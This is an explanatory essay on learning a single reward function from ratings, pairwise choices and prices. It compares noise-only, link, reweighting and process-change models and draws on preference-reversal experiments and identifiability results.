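# Learning one reward from ratings, choices and prices: separate scales, offsets and weights for each kind of feedback, or separate noise only

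## How ratings, choices and prices are pooled into one reward

Reward learning uses people's answers to estimate a function that gives every option a number for how good it is. The options might be chatbot replies, robot paths or gambles. Engineers train AI systems to produce options with high numbers. Economists estimate much the same function, which they call utility, to predict what people will choose or buy.

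People can give feedback by choosing between two options, rating one option on a scale, or stating a price for it. Each of these is a feedback mode, which the psychology literature calls a "response mode". An analyst who wants to learn a single function from several modes normally assumes that all the answers depend on one unobserved number per option, the latent reward. But the same people often rank the same options differently when they choose than when they rate or price them. The analyst can treat this disagreement as noise, or she can give each mode its own parameters, in which case she has to say what those parameters measure.

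Feedback modes are pooled because each leaves something out. A comparison shows which of two options is better, but not whether either is good. A rating places an option on an absolute scale, but often too coarsely to separate two close ones. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) combines ratings and comparisons for this reason. It aims to find the best few items in a large pool, such as job applicants or language models, with a small number of human judgements. A few thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings roughly identify the contenders, and comparisons then rank them. Starting with comparisons would waste judgements, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of items, and comparing the two worst items barely helps to find the best. Prices add a value in money, which a planner can compare with a cost.

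In *MAVRL*, Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) make a broader version of the case, for agents in simulated control tasks. An expert's demonstration provides information about the situations the expert passed through but little about others. An emergency stop marks behaviour as unacceptable without showing what would have been better. They also object to the common shortcut of training one reward model per kind of feedback and averaging the results, because someone must then reconcile the models' scales.

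### One reward, separate noise

In the simplest pooled model the modes differ only in how noisy they are. A person who compares options i and j senses the reward of each with some random error and picks whichever seems higher at that moment. If the errors are independent and follow the same Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), their difference follows a logistic curve, and the probability of choosing i is

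P(i over j) = σ(β_c (r_i − r_j)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here r_i and r_j are the latent rewards, and β_c sets how closely choices track them. The inverse of β_c is the temperature of the choice mode, and a higher temperature makes choices more random. With a reward gap of 0.06, the better option is chosen 65% of the time when β_c is 10 and 95% of the time when β_c is 50. When β_c is 0, each option is equally likely to be chosen, whatever the gap.

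A rating needs no second option. It is the reward plus an error with a variance of its own:

y_i = r_i + ε_i, where ε_i ~ N(0, s_r²).

A price takes the same form with another variance, s_p². If the errors are independent of one another, the probability of the whole data set is the product of the probabilities of the single answers. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which for choices and ratings is, up to a constant,

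Σ log σ(β_c (r_i − r_j)) − Σ [ (y_i − r_i)² / (2 s_r²) + log s_r ].

The sum on the left covers the choices in which someone picked i over j, and the sum on the right covers the ratings. In the noise-only model, the analyst looks for the rewards and noise parameters that make the total as large as possible. The smaller s_r is, the more the ratings influence the estimated rewards relative to the choices, so the noise parameters act as weights that she would otherwise have to set by hand.

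The choice formula is much older than reward learning. Statisticians know it as the Bradley–Terry model, after a paper of 1952. For any number of options it becomes the Boltzmann rule, in which the probability of an option c grows exponentially with its reward:

P(c) = exp(β r(c)) / Σ exp(β r(c′)), with the sum over all available options c′.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) showed that many kinds of human behaviour fit this rule. The method is to list the options the person had, including unstated ones, and translate each into something that has a reward, such as a path for a robot. For example, a person can press a robot's off switch or leave it alone. Pressing it translates into the robot's path so far followed by standing still, and leaving it alone into the path the robot was about to complete, so the press is a comparison between the two paths. The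 paper also treats praise and punishment as a comparison between what the robot did and what the person had expected of it. The same two steps apply to demonstrations, physical corrections and spoken instructions.

They also justified the exponential form as the most random behaviour for someone whose average reward is within a fixed distance of the best available. A larger distance means a lower β. For mixed data, they multiplied the probabilities as above, with a β for each observation. Many earlier studies had used one fixed β for every kind of feedback. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) argued for fitting a separate β to each kind.

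In the noise-only model, modes can differ only in how often people make mistakes. With enough repetitions, every mode gives the same order of options, however large the noise.

### A scale for each mode

Few real ratings look like the reward plus an error. A five-star rating and a dollar price cannot both equal the same r. Some raters are lenient, and most scales run out at the top. The link model therefore puts a function between the reward and the answer:

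y_i = a + b·g(r_i) + ε_i, where b > 0 and g is monotone, so that a higher reward never gives a lower expected answer.

When a = 0, b = 1 and g(r) = r, this reduces to the noise-only model. The new parameters describe how a person turns an impression into a mark on the form.

Both of the 2026 systems above take roughly this approach. Goldberger and Rudi treat a rating as a comparison with an unseen threshold t. The probability of a thumbs-up for item i is Φ(β_0 (r_i − t)), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, used in place of the logistic curve. Comparisons have their own precision, β_1. The model adds only the threshold to separate noise. Baur and colleagues allow more flexibility. In their model, a person gives rating k when the reward plus noise falls between two cutpoints. The cutpoints need not be evenly spaced, so the step from four stars to five can take more reward than the step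 from two to three.

Baur and colleagues tested their method on simulated feedback, in which a program generates every answer from one true reward. Such a test can show that a method recovers a reward that exists, but not whether human answers come from one. They list real human feedback, with its biases and dependence on context, as future work.

### The reversals of 1971

Psychologists had reasons for doubt half a century earlier. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, built pairs of bets to find out whether choices and prices come from the same underlying values. One pair from their third experiment, in dollars as Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992), in *A Change-of-Process Theory for Contextual Effects and Preference Reversals*, restate it, was this:

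- Safe bet: a .97 chance to win $4, otherwise lose $1.
- Long shot: a .31 chance to win $16, otherwise lose $1.50.

The exact odds were 35/36 and 11/36, so the bets were worth almost the same on average, $3.86 and $3.85. People tended to choose the safe bet but then ask a higher price for the long shot. This is a preference reversal, in which two modes give opposite rankings of the same pair of options.

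In the first experiment, the largest group, 173 students, chose within six pairs of this type with no money at stake, and about an hour later named a minimum selling price for each bet. Of these students, 127 (73%) reversed every time they had chosen the safe bet, by asking more for the long shot. The opposite reversal, choosing the long shot and asking more for the safe bet, was rare, and 144 students never made it. Students who reversed had reported preferences as strong as those of students who stayed consistent, so indifference does not explain the pattern.

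The third experiment had only 14 students but was run far more carefully. The experimenter worked with each student alone, went through every choice and every price three times, reminded them of their earlier answers before the final round, and then played the bets for real winnings. Six students reversed whenever they chose the safe bet, and five more did so some of the time. Lichtenstein and Slovic kept a transcript of an interview with one student who reversed every time. He chose the safe bet and priced it at 400 points in all three rounds, but priced the long shot at 500, 650 and 550.

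Lichtenstein and Slovic also tested a noise-only explanation, in which a person truly prefers the safe bet with some probability p, the same for choosing and pricing, and misreports that preference at a rate that may differ between the two. Fitting the data from all three experiments would require p(1 − p) to lie between .27 and .32, which is impossible because it never exceeds .25. At the nearest possible value, p = .5, reversals in the two directions should be equally common whatever the error rates. In the first experiment, 42.5% of the paired answers were reversals in the predicted direction and 3.1% were reversals in the other. These results rule out the version in which a person errs equally often whichever bet they prefer, but do not by themselves rule out every explanation that relies on noise.

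Preference reversals violate procedure invariance, the assumption that equivalent ways of asking give the same preference order. The noise-only and link models both make this assumption, because in both the expected answers in every mode follow the order of r.

### Different weights, or a different rule

Lichtenstein and Slovic explained the reversals by suggesting that someone who prices an attractive bet starts from the amount to win and adjusts it downwards for everything else, usually by too little. Someone who chooses between two bets has no such starting point. Their second experiment, with 49 pairs of bets, supports this explanation, since prices and choices depended mainly on different attributes. The ratio of the two winning amounts correlated .55 with the number of people who priced the long shot higher, but only −.03 with the number who chose the safe bet. The difference between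 the two possible losses correlated .82 with choices and had no differential effect on prices.

The reweighting model writes this down directly. If x_k is the value of an option on attribute k, then its reward in mode m is

r_m = Σ_k w_mk x_k.

The mode-specific weights represent shifts of attention. For example, people asked for a price give more weight to dollar amounts. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic developed this idea into a general theory in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (1988).

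An example with invented numbers shows how the weights can affect a comparison between two chatbot answers. Answer A scores 0.9 on accuracy and 0.3 on style, and answer B scores 0.6 on accuracy and 0.8 on style. People weight accuracy at 0.7 and style at 0.3 when they choose between answers, but at 0.4 and 0.6 when they rate them.

| | Accuracy | Style | Reward under choice weights | Reward under rating weights |
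|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Answer B | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

A does better in the choices, and B in the ratings. Their ranking switches at an accuracy weight of 0.625, which lies between the two modes.

The reweighting model fits both modes of such data exactly, but a noise-only model has to treat a consistent pattern in one of them as noise. If it places B above A, as the ratings do, and this is the only pair, it fits the choices best by setting β_c to zero and treating them as coin tosses. If it places A above B, it has to increase the variance of the ratings until a gap of 0.18 in the wrong direction could plausibly be due to chance.

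So can a model that leaves the attribute values alone and changes how people combine them. In a process-change model

r_m = f_m(x_1, …, x_K),

where the x_k are the same in every mode and the rule f_m is not. The new element stands for a switch of strategy, for example from multiplying to adding. Mellers, Chang and colleagues (1992), in *Preferences, Prices, and Ratings in Risky Decision Making*, proposed a specific version for simple gambles with a probability p of winning an amount x and otherwise nothing:

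rating = J_A[ k·s(p) + u(x) ]

price = J_B[ s(p)·u(x) ]

The functions s and u turn probabilities and dollars into subjective values and are identical in the two modes. The constant k puts these values on a common scale, and J_A and J_B are monotone links. For illustration, suppose that s(p) = p, u(x) = x and k = 20, and ignore the small losses in the 1971 pair. Adding gives 23.4 for the safe bet and 22.2 for the long shot, while multiplying gives 3.88 and 4.96. The order of the bets reverses even though the subjective values of the money and the odds stay the same.

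If people choose between the two chatbot answers by the weighted sum above but rate them by multiplying accuracy by style, the ratings are 0.27 for A and 0.48 for B, so B again wins only in the ratings. One reversed pair is therefore not enough to tell whether people choose and rate with different weights or different rules.

Mellers and colleagues split a judgement into three functions: H turns the facts about an option into subjective values, C combines these values into one impression, and J turns the impression into an answer. This split shows where the models differ. The link model lets J differ between modes, and the process-change model lets C differ. Mellers and colleagues place mode-dependent weights under H. The four models form a loose hierarchy, with noise-only at the bottom, followed by link, reweighting and process-change. The higher models do not strictly contain the lower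 ones, however, and an analyst can add a link to either of the top two.

### What a better fit would mean

All of this assumes that the person had a preference before anyone asked. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviewed two decades of research on preference reversals and related effects and concluded that people often do not. Instead, they construct a preference while answering, partly under the influence of the question. The noise-only and link models treat an answer as a possibly inaccurate report of an existing preference. The models on the upper rungs also fit that view, if one mode of feedback distorts what a person really values, but they fit constructed preferences equally well.

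In Lichtenstein and Slovic's 1971 study, the experimenter interviewed eleven of the students who had preferred the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot, and pressed them to reconsider. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three changed only after she showed them how she could use their answers as a money pump. She could sell them the long shot at their own high price, swap it for the safe bet they preferred, buy that back at their own lower price, and start again. Two refused to change their answers, which they insisted reflected their true feelings. The nine who changed may have corrected a mistake, or they may have made up a new preference to satisfy the experimenter.

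In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) raise the same doubt about the human judgements that companies use to train language models. They warn that random-choice models do not separate weak preferences from answers with no preference behind them, or from answers that change with wording and presentation order. Under such a model, picking one reply over another 75% of the time counts as a weak preference, which they accept is often the right reading.

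Between the two chatbot answers, a system that learns the choice weights will favour A, and one that learns the rating weights will favour B. Users may have settled views on accuracy and style that the rating form distorts, or they may have no settled view and form one in response to each type of question. The fitted weights and the quality of the fit are the same in both cases. A noise-only model would have fitted badly, which would have given an analyst a reason to ask which case applied. The better fit of a higher rung may therefore show a real effect of the response mode, or it may only remove the misfit that would have revealed the lack of a stable preference.

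## Why a separate monotone scale for each mode cannot explain a reversed order

The link model lets the analyst shift, stretch and bend each mode's scale, but these adjustments cannot explain why one mode ranks A above B and another ranks B above A.

Suppose there is no noise and mode m turns the reward r_i of option i into the answer f_m(r_i), where f_m is strictly increasing. If mode 1 ranks A above B, then f_1(r_A) > f_1(r_B), so r_A > r_B. Since f_2 is also strictly increasing, f_2(r_A) > f_2(r_B), and mode 2 ranks A above B too. This holds for every pair of options and every pair of modes, and the analyst does not need to know the functions.

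A weakly increasing function can have flat stretches, as on a five-star form where everything above some level gets five stars. Flat stretches can make two options tie in one mode when another mode ranks one above the other, but they cannot make the two modes rank the options in opposite orders.

Experimental psychologists use this result as a test, called state-trace analysis. They plot each condition of an experiment as a point, with one measure on each axis. If both measures increase with a single latent variable, no point can be higher than another on one axis and lower on the other. *A hierarchical Bayesian state trace analysis for assessing monotonicity* (Sadil, Cowell and Huber, 2019) explains that a plot that breaks this rule refutes every model with one latent variable and monotone links, but a plot that follows it does not refute models with two latent variables. The two variables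 may have moved together in that experiment. For example, ratings and choices will agree about a set of chatbot answers in which the accurate ones are also the stylish ones, even if people weight accuracy and style differently in the two modes.

Many differences between modes do not involve order. Stephens, Matzke and Hayes (2019), in *Disappearing dissociations in experimental psychology*, distinguish interactions that a monotone rescaling of the answers can remove from those that no such rescaling can remove. They reanalysed experiments on reasoning and category learning that other researchers had cited as evidence for two mental processes, and much of that evidence disappeared once they allowed for monotone rescaling.

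In one of the gambling experiments by Mellers and colleagues, students rated the same 36 gambles about 10 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 80, when most of the other gambles were poor than when most were good. The order of the 36 stayed nearly the same, so a separate link for each set of surrounding gambles can account for the shift. But changing the response mode from ratings to prices reversed the order of some gambles. When most of the other gambles were poor, a .94 chance of $3 got an average rating of 55 and an average price of $2.03, while a .05 chance of $56.70 got an average rating of 42 and an average price of $3.12. No monotone rescaling of average ratings into average prices can produce this reversal.

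### The same result with noisy answers

Real answers vary, so the result needs a version for someone who answers the same questions many times. It rests on three assumptions:

- The person chooses A over B more than half the time exactly when r_A > r_B.
- For every mark t on the rating scale, the chance that an option scores above t depends only on its reward, and never falls as the reward rises.
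- The errors in the ratings of A and B are independent.

The logistic choice rule meets the condition on choices at any finite temperature. A monotone link with the same error distribution for every option meets the condition on ratings, and so does a single set of cutpoints applied to every option. Educational testing uses the same kind of model, with ability in place of reward. *Conditional Association and Unidimensionality in Monotone Latent Variable Models* studies this whole class of models and derives another test for it, which requires all the answers to be positively associated in a strong sense that the paper defines.

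Now suppose that r_A > r_B. Let Y_A and Y_B be the ratings of the two options, and let Y_B′ be a second, independent rating of B. Because the ratings of A are shifted upwards relative to those of B,

P(Y_B > Y_A) ≤ P(Y_B > Y_B′) ≤ 1/2.

The last step holds because two independent ratings of the same option are equally likely to be the higher one, so neither can be higher more than half the time. Someone who chooses A over B more than half the time must have r_A > r_B and therefore cannot rate B higher more than half the time, which rules out a majority reversal.

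The proof does not use the value of any temperature, offset or link, so changing them cannot explain a reversed order. It applies to prices as well as ratings. It also applies to the two 2026 systems described earlier, because Goldberger and Rudi use one threshold for all items and Baur and colleagues use one set of cutpoints.

If the errors in two ratings are not independent, the better item can get the lower rating more often than not. Suppose A and B have equal rewards, and a person rates them 3 and 1, 1 and 2, or 2 and 3, equally often. Each item then gets 1, 2 and 3 equally often, but B is rated higher two times in three. B would still usually be rated higher if A were slightly better. Comparing the average ratings avoids this problem, because shifting a whole distribution upward cannot lower its average, whether or not the errors are independent.

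### Lopsided reversals

The link model can produce far more reversals in one direction than in the other, though experimenters have often taken such an imbalance as proof that noise is not the cause. For example, suppose a person prefers A, chooses it 60% of the time and rates it higher 90% of the time, with independent errors. She chooses A but rates B higher in 0.6 × 0.1 = 6% of cases, and chooses B but rates A higher in 0.4 × 0.9 = 36%. Because her choices are noisier than her ratings, the second kind of reversal is six times as common as the first, even though she favours A in both modes.

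The table compares her with someone who also chooses A 60% of the time but rates it higher only 40% of the time.

| | Chooses A | Rates A higher | Chooses A, rates B higher | Chooses B, rates A higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy chooser | 60% | 90% | 6% | 36% |
| Majority reverser | 60% | 40% | 36% | 16% |

The majority reverser breaks the link model, although her reversals are less lopsided. If g is the chance of choosing A and h the chance of rating it higher, the difference between the two kinds of reversal is

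g(1 − h) − (1 − g)h = g − h.

The imbalance therefore measures how far apart g and h are, but not whether they lie on opposite sides of one half, as a majority reversal requires. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, the gap between 42.5% and 3.1% shows that students chose the safe bet far more often than they priced it higher, but not that any one student would usually choose the safe bet and usually price the other bet higher.

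Many papers make the problem worse by reporting the share of reversals separately for cases in which people chose the safe bet and cases in which they chose the long shot. Braga, in *Is Preference Reversal Just Stochastic Variation?*, points out that for one person with independent errors these rates are 1 − h and h, where h is the probability that she prices the safe bet higher. If h is low, she will show the familiar asymmetry, with more reversals after choosing the safe bet, however often she chooses it. But the two rates should then add up to one, and in most studies they add up to between 0.7 and 0.9, so Braga does not conclude that noise explains the experiments.

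### Averages over people and over items

Everything so far concerns a single person, but most published reversals come from comparing groups. In the following example, three people rate A and B, and each chooses the one they rate higher.

| | Rating of A | Rating of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 6 | 5 | A |
| Person 2 | 6 | 5 | A |
| Person 3 | 2 | 9 | B |
| Group | 4.7 on average | 6.3 on average | A, by two to one |

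A vote counts each person's preference once, whereas an average gives more influence to the person with the widest gap between the options. An analyst who fits one reward per option to the pooled answers will therefore find a conflict between the modes, even though each person ranks the options the same way in both.

Comparing votes with votes is safer, but it can still mislead. Suppose a share q of a population prefers A, and count a tie as half a vote for each option. In any mode, those who prefer A give it between half and all of their votes, and the rest give it between none and half of theirs. A's share of all votes can then lie anywhere from q/2 to (1 + q)/2, a range of 50 percentage points. A can therefore win a majority in one mode and lose it in another without any person's own majority reversing.

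The students' answers in the experiment by Mellers and colleagues come very close to that limit. Of those who gave ratings, 54% rated a .94 chance of $3 above a .17 chance of $56.70, and 35% rated it below. In a separate group who gave prices, 10% priced it higher and 89% priced it lower. With ties split evenly, the gap between the groups is 49 points. The link model could only just fit this gap, and only under assumptions that are hard to believe. About a fifth of the students would have to prefer the near-certain $3, and nearly everyone else would have to rate the pair at random but almost never make a mistake if asked to price it.

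Averaging over items can also reverse the order, even with a single rater. Suppose chatbot X always gives answers with a reward of 0.6, while half of chatbot Y's answers have a reward of 0 and the other half have a reward of 1. X is better on average, 0.6 to 0.5. If the rater's marks follow 10r², X averages 3.6 and Y averages 5. The averages rank Y above X, even though the marks never put two individual answers in the wrong order. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) gives the general condition for systems that generate text: averaging reverses the true preference when the ratings overstate the worse system's quality, relative to the better one's, by more than the real difference between them.

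Economists have had the same argument about happiness surveys. Bond and Lang (2019) argue in *The sad truth about happiness scales* that standard methods cannot establish which of two groups is happier on average unless the variance of happiness is exactly equal in both. Otherwise, a monotone transformation of the scale can reverse the ranking. In reply, *How threatening are transformations of happiness scales to subjective wellbeing research* offers a simple test of whether any relabelling of the scores could reverse a given regression result. Where none could, it argues, Bond and Lang's reversals become speculative. The possibility of a reversal therefore has to be checked in each dataset and is no reason to dismiss every comparison of averages.

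### Noise that depends on the option

The proof also assumed that the spread and shape of the errors depend only on the reward. Suppose instead that a person prices an option at exp(r + ε) dollars, where r is the reward and ε is the error. A has a reward of 1 and no error, and B has a reward of 0.8 and a normal error with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A's price is always $2.72. B's median price is $2.23, but occasional high prices raise its average to $3.67. If the person usually chooses A, average prices would show a reversal but median prices would not.

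Careless answers can have a larger effect. Braga considers people whose attention sometimes lapses, so that they name a price at random between zero and the most the bet can pay. One pair of bets from past experiments offers a 97% chance of £8 and a 31% chance of £32. If both prices are random, the long shot gets the higher one 87.5% of the time, because its price can go as high as £32. The order can reverse even when only some prices are random. If a person truly values the safe bet at £7 and the long shot at £6, but two in five of her prices are random, she prices the long shot higher about 51% of the time. If she also makes two in five of her choices by tossing a coin, she still chooses the safe bet 80% of the time. The majority order therefore reverses between choices and prices, even though lapses are equally frequent in both. Braga thinks such wild prices should be rare, and that most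 pricing errors are smaller and more symmetric.

The variation can also lie in the preference itself. *Noisy Preferences in Risky Choice* (Bhatia and Loomes, 2017) describes a person who chooses between a sure $5 and an even chance of $10 or nothing. She values x dollars at x^α, where α varies from moment to moment, uniformly between 0.4 and 1.4. She is risk averse when α is below 1, as it is on average (0.9). Yet with some ordinary choice noise added, she takes the gamble 53% of the time. This is because the gamble's value exceeds that of the sure $5 by 3.04 when α is 1.4, but falls short by only 0.65 when α is 0.4. She picks the gamble about 95% of the time when α is 1.4, and noise still leads her to pick it about 34% of the time when α is 0.4. If she priced the gamble without error, using her α at the time, she would price it below $5 on 60% of occasions. She therefore shows a majority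 reversal even though nothing about her depends on the mode.

Even without any errors in answering, changing preferences can have this effect. In Braga's example, a person is equally likely to be in any of three moods:

| | Value of the safe bet | Value of the long shot |
|---|---|---|
| Mood 1 | £3 | £2 |
| Mood 2 | £5 | £4 |
| Mood 3 | £1 | £6 |

She makes each choice in a single mood, so she picks the safe bet two times in three. But she prices the two bets at different moments, possibly in different moods, and only three of the nine equally likely combinations of moods put the safe bet higher. Braga calculates that someone who maximises expected utility in every mood and chooses the safe bet half the time could price it higher as rarely as 12.5% of the time or as often as 87.5%. The moods needed for a large gap seem strange, though, since few people would value a nearly certain prize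 at £1, £3 and £5 equally often. Braga judges the patterns of preference that would reproduce the usual reversals hard to justify.

A majority reversal therefore refutes the link model as defined here, in which each option has a single reward and options with the same reward have the same noise. It does not refute every account based on noise, but anyone defending another such account has to say which options the noise affects and in which direction.

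### Ties on coarse scales

A thumbs-up form gives the same mark to a good answer and an excellent one. Suppose a person prefers A to B, and over many rounds A gets the higher mark 30% of the time, B gets it 20% of the time, and the two tie in the other half. An analyst who counts ties as votes against A will find a majority reversal, even though A wins 60% of the rounds that aren't ties. Comparing the 30% with the 20%, or giving half of each tie to each option, avoids this error.

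How often ties occur depends heavily on the size of the steps. In one of Braga's cases, the two bets get equal prices 14% of the time if people must answer in whole pounds up to £5, but 0.15% of the time if they may answer in pence.

### Offsets that depend on the option

The analyst can absorb a majority reversal by letting the offset vary from option to option:

y_i = a_i + r_i + ε_i.

In the earlier example of two chatbot answers, A led in the choices by 0.72 to 0.66 and B led in the ratings by 0.72 to 0.54. Adding offsets of −0.18 for A and +0.06 for B to the choice values gives the rating values exactly. She could call these offsets quirks of the rating form and keep the choice rewards as the true ones.

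But these offsets equal 0.3 times an answer's style score minus 0.3 times its accuracy score. Adding them to the reward moves 0.3 of weight from accuracy to style, which is precisely how the rating weights differ from the choice weights. In general, if the reward is Σ w_k x_ik and the offset is Σ d_k x_ik, then

a_i + r_i = Σ (w_k + d_k) x_ik.

This is a reweighting model. Conversely, the difference between any two sets of weights can be written as an offset that depends on the attributes. The two descriptions give the same expected answer for every option, so no amount of rating and choice data can distinguish them. An offset that depends on the product of two attributes, rather than on their weighted sum, amounts to a process-change model.

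Psychologists have proposed a link of this kind. *Expression Theory and the measurement of apparently labile values* argues that people can have stable preferences and still give inconsistent answers, because of how they express an inner impression on each response scale. As Mellers and colleagues describe the theory, a person judges how far a gamble falls below its best outcome, as a fraction of the distance from best to worst. She then chooses the response that is the same fraction of the way down the response scale. The rating scale runs from 0 to 80 for every gamble, but the price scale runs from each gamble's worst outcome to its best.

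This explains the reversal in the average answers above. On the rating form, the .94 chance of $3 falls short of the top by a fraction of 0.31, and the .05 chance of $56.70 by 0.48. The prices fall short of the prizes by fractions of 0.32 and 0.94. The near-certain $3 has the smaller shortfall both times, and the long shot gets the higher price only because 6% of $56.70 is more than 68% of $3.

Yet the theory lets the link depend on an attribute. If a gamble pays W or nothing, and the price falls short of W by a fraction λ, then

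log(price) = log(1 − λ) + log W.

The term log W is an offset that varies with the prize. If log(1 − λ) is a weighted sum of the logs of the probability and the prize, the price only adds one to the weight of the prize.

Expression theory fixes the form of this offset in advance, so it can be tested. It implies that the fractions from ratings and from prices should rank all the gambles in the same order. Mellers and colleagues found that the two rankings differed for their 36 gambles. The fractions from prices depended mainly on the probability of winning, while those from ratings depended on both the probability and the amount.

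An analyst who gives every option its own free offset in every mode avoids that risk, but the ratings then contribute nothing to the estimated rewards. Whatever rewards r_i she estimates from the choices, she can set a_i to the average rating of option i minus r_i, and the model will match every average rating exactly. It would match them just as well if someone had shuffled the ratings among the options. The model also can't predict the average rating of a new option, because she has no offset for it.

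## What the data can identify once each mode has its own parameters

A model can fit every answer perfectly and still leave some of its parameters undetermined. If two sets of parameters give every possible answer the same probability, more answers cannot distinguish them, and the analyst has to pick one by convention. Some of these choices are as harmless as choosing between metres and feet, but others affect which option a system trained on the reward will favour.

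### Scales and offsets

Comparisons alone fix only the products β_c(r_i − r_j). If someone picks the better of two chatbot answers 65% of the time, the reward gap could be 0.06 with β_c at 10, or 0.6 with β_c at 1. Adding the same constant to every reward also leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, as Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) point out in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* The analyst can therefore set β_c to 1 and one option's reward to 0 without changing the order of the options or the relative size of the gaps.

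Comparisons reveal how much better one option is than another only because people make mistakes. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which rewards remain indistinguishable even with unlimited data of each kind. They found that comparisons with Boltzmann noise narrow down the reward more than comparisons without noise. Someone who never errs always picks the better option, however small the gap in reward, while a noisy person's error rate depends on the size of the gap. Skalse and colleagues warn that inferring the gap this way relies heavily on the exact form of the noise.

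In the noise-only model, ratings supply the missing scale. If two answers have average ratings of 0.72 and 0.66, the gap is 0.06, and a choice share of 65% then puts β_c at about 10. But ratings with a free slope b and offset a no longer do this. For any c > 0 and any d, the analyst can make the replacements

r → c·r + d, β_c → β_c / c, b → b / c, a → a − b·d / c

and every choice probability and every expected rating stays as it was. What remains fixed is the exchange rate between the modes, b/β_c. The data may show, for instance, that an option rated one point higher wins 73% of its comparisons. They cannot show whether this is because people choose carefully or because the rating form squeezes large differences in reward into a few points.

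A constant offset in the choice mode cancels, because (r_i + a_c) − (r_j + a_c) = r_i − r_j. It can only matter if it applies to one side of the screen:

P(first over second) = σ(β_c (r_first − r_second) + a_c).

An analyst can measure position bias, the tendency to favor an option because of where it appears, by showing pairs in both orders. Suppose a person picks A 80% of the time when A comes first and 60% of the time when it comes second. The log-odds are 1.39 and 0.41. Their average, 0.90, comes from the rewards. Half their difference, 0.49, is the position bias. With a bias that size, the person would pick the first of two equally good options 62% of the time. If A had always come first, the analyst would have counted the bias as part of A's reward.

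Demonstrations leave more of the reward undetermined. Adding a bonus for entering a situation and an equal penalty for leaving it, discounted for time, does not change the person's best course of action. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that an expert's behaviour identifies the reward only up to such terms, which analysts remove by normalisation. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), the normalised reward may differ from the person's own if she does not behave as the model assumes.

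### Unknown links

If people's choices don't follow a logistic curve, a logistic model still returns a reward, but that reward depends on which pairs people compared. Pukdee and colleagues show that the fit comes as close as it can to the true choice probabilities on average, weighting each pair by how often it came up. Two analysts who ask the same people about the same options can therefore estimate different rewards if they present the pairs at different frequencies.

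Suppose the analyst assumes only that the link σ is strictly increasing and symmetric. Symmetry means that σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), which rules out a position bias. Then σ(0) = 1/2, and a person chooses A over B more than half the time exactly when r_A > r_B. With enough repetitions of every pair, the analyst can recover the order of the options, whatever the shape of σ.

Zhang and Ying (2025), in *Sign-SZPO*, use this fact to train simulated robots. Their method nudges the robot's controller in a random direction, collects comparisons between the old and new behaviour, and takes a majority vote. If the new behaviour wins, the controller moves in the direction of the nudge, and otherwise in the opposite direction. The method never estimates how much better one behaviour is. The convergence proof also assumes that the link is smooth, with a positive slope at zero, and that the expected reward changes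 smoothly with the controller's settings. Under these assumptions, more updates and more votes per update bring the method closer to a point where the expected reward is flat. However many votes there are, though, a controller that is usually slightly better but occasionally much worse can win with a lower average reward. This error shrinks only if people judge larger batches of behaviour at once.

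Zhang and Ying tested the method against ZPG, an earlier method of theirs that assumes a logistic link. A program supplied the comparisons. When the program used a logistic link on a simulated running robot, ZPG reached an average return of 1,734 and the new method reached 1,589. When the program used a linear link, ZPG fell to 1,346 and the new method to 1,542.

Another approach is to estimate the curve along with the rewards. Yamasaki (2026), in *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data*, starts with the logistic curve and fits a strength for each player or team. Isotonic, or order-preserving, regression then finds the non-decreasing curve closest to the observed win rates. If pairs with strength gaps of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 have win rates of 55%, 70% and 64%, the last two are in the wrong order, so the method gives both their average, 67%. It then refits the strengths to the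 new curve and repeats the two steps. The model still assumes that the win probability depends only on the difference in strength, and that the curve is symmetric.

The training error never rises during fitting, but the procedure can stop short of the best fit, and too many rounds make predictions worse. In simulations, re-estimating the curve once usually worked best. Yamasaki also tested the model on one season each of English football, American baseball and men's tennis. In the tennis data, only 2,522 of the 104,196 possible pairs of players had met. The model predicted results for unseen pairs better than the logistic version when it had few pairs to learn from, and in tennis this advantage held over a wider range of numbers of training pairs. It also ranked players better in most cases, apparently in part because it left players tied where there was too little data. Such ties arise because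 the fitted curve can be flat at 50%, which gives players with different strengths even chances. Yamasaki therefore ranks players by the sum of their predicted win probabilities against everyone else rather than by their strengths.

Comparisons can reveal more than an order even when the link is unknown. If A beats B as often as B beats C, the two gaps are equal under every strictly increasing link, so B lies halfway between A and C. With enough options at enough different distances, such equalities determine the relative sizes of the gaps. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) gives the formal condition for language models. If there are at least three possible replies to a prompt and their rewards are varied enough, two reward functions that fit the same comparisons can differ only by a slope shared across prompts and an offset for each prompt. This is because the gap from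 A to C is the sum of the gaps from A to B and from B to C, and a monotone rescaling that preserves all such sums must be a straight line. With only a handful of options, the analyst gets the order and some inequalities between gaps.

Some forms also ask how much better the preferred option is. *When Less Is More* (Xu, Zhang and Wang, 2025) models such answers and proves that discarding the strength ratings can give a more accurate ranking. But its model assumes that "much better" and "slightly better" occur in the same proportions however large the gap between the options is, so the strength ratings can only add variance. The result does not apply to people who say "much better" more often when the gap is larger.

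### Lining up the scales

If the link between reward and expected rating can be any monotone function, ratings alone identify only the order of the rewards. For example, cubing every reward and taking the cube root inside the link leaves every expected rating unchanged. The analyst therefore has to get the distances between rewards from the comparisons, and some options must appear in both kinds of data.

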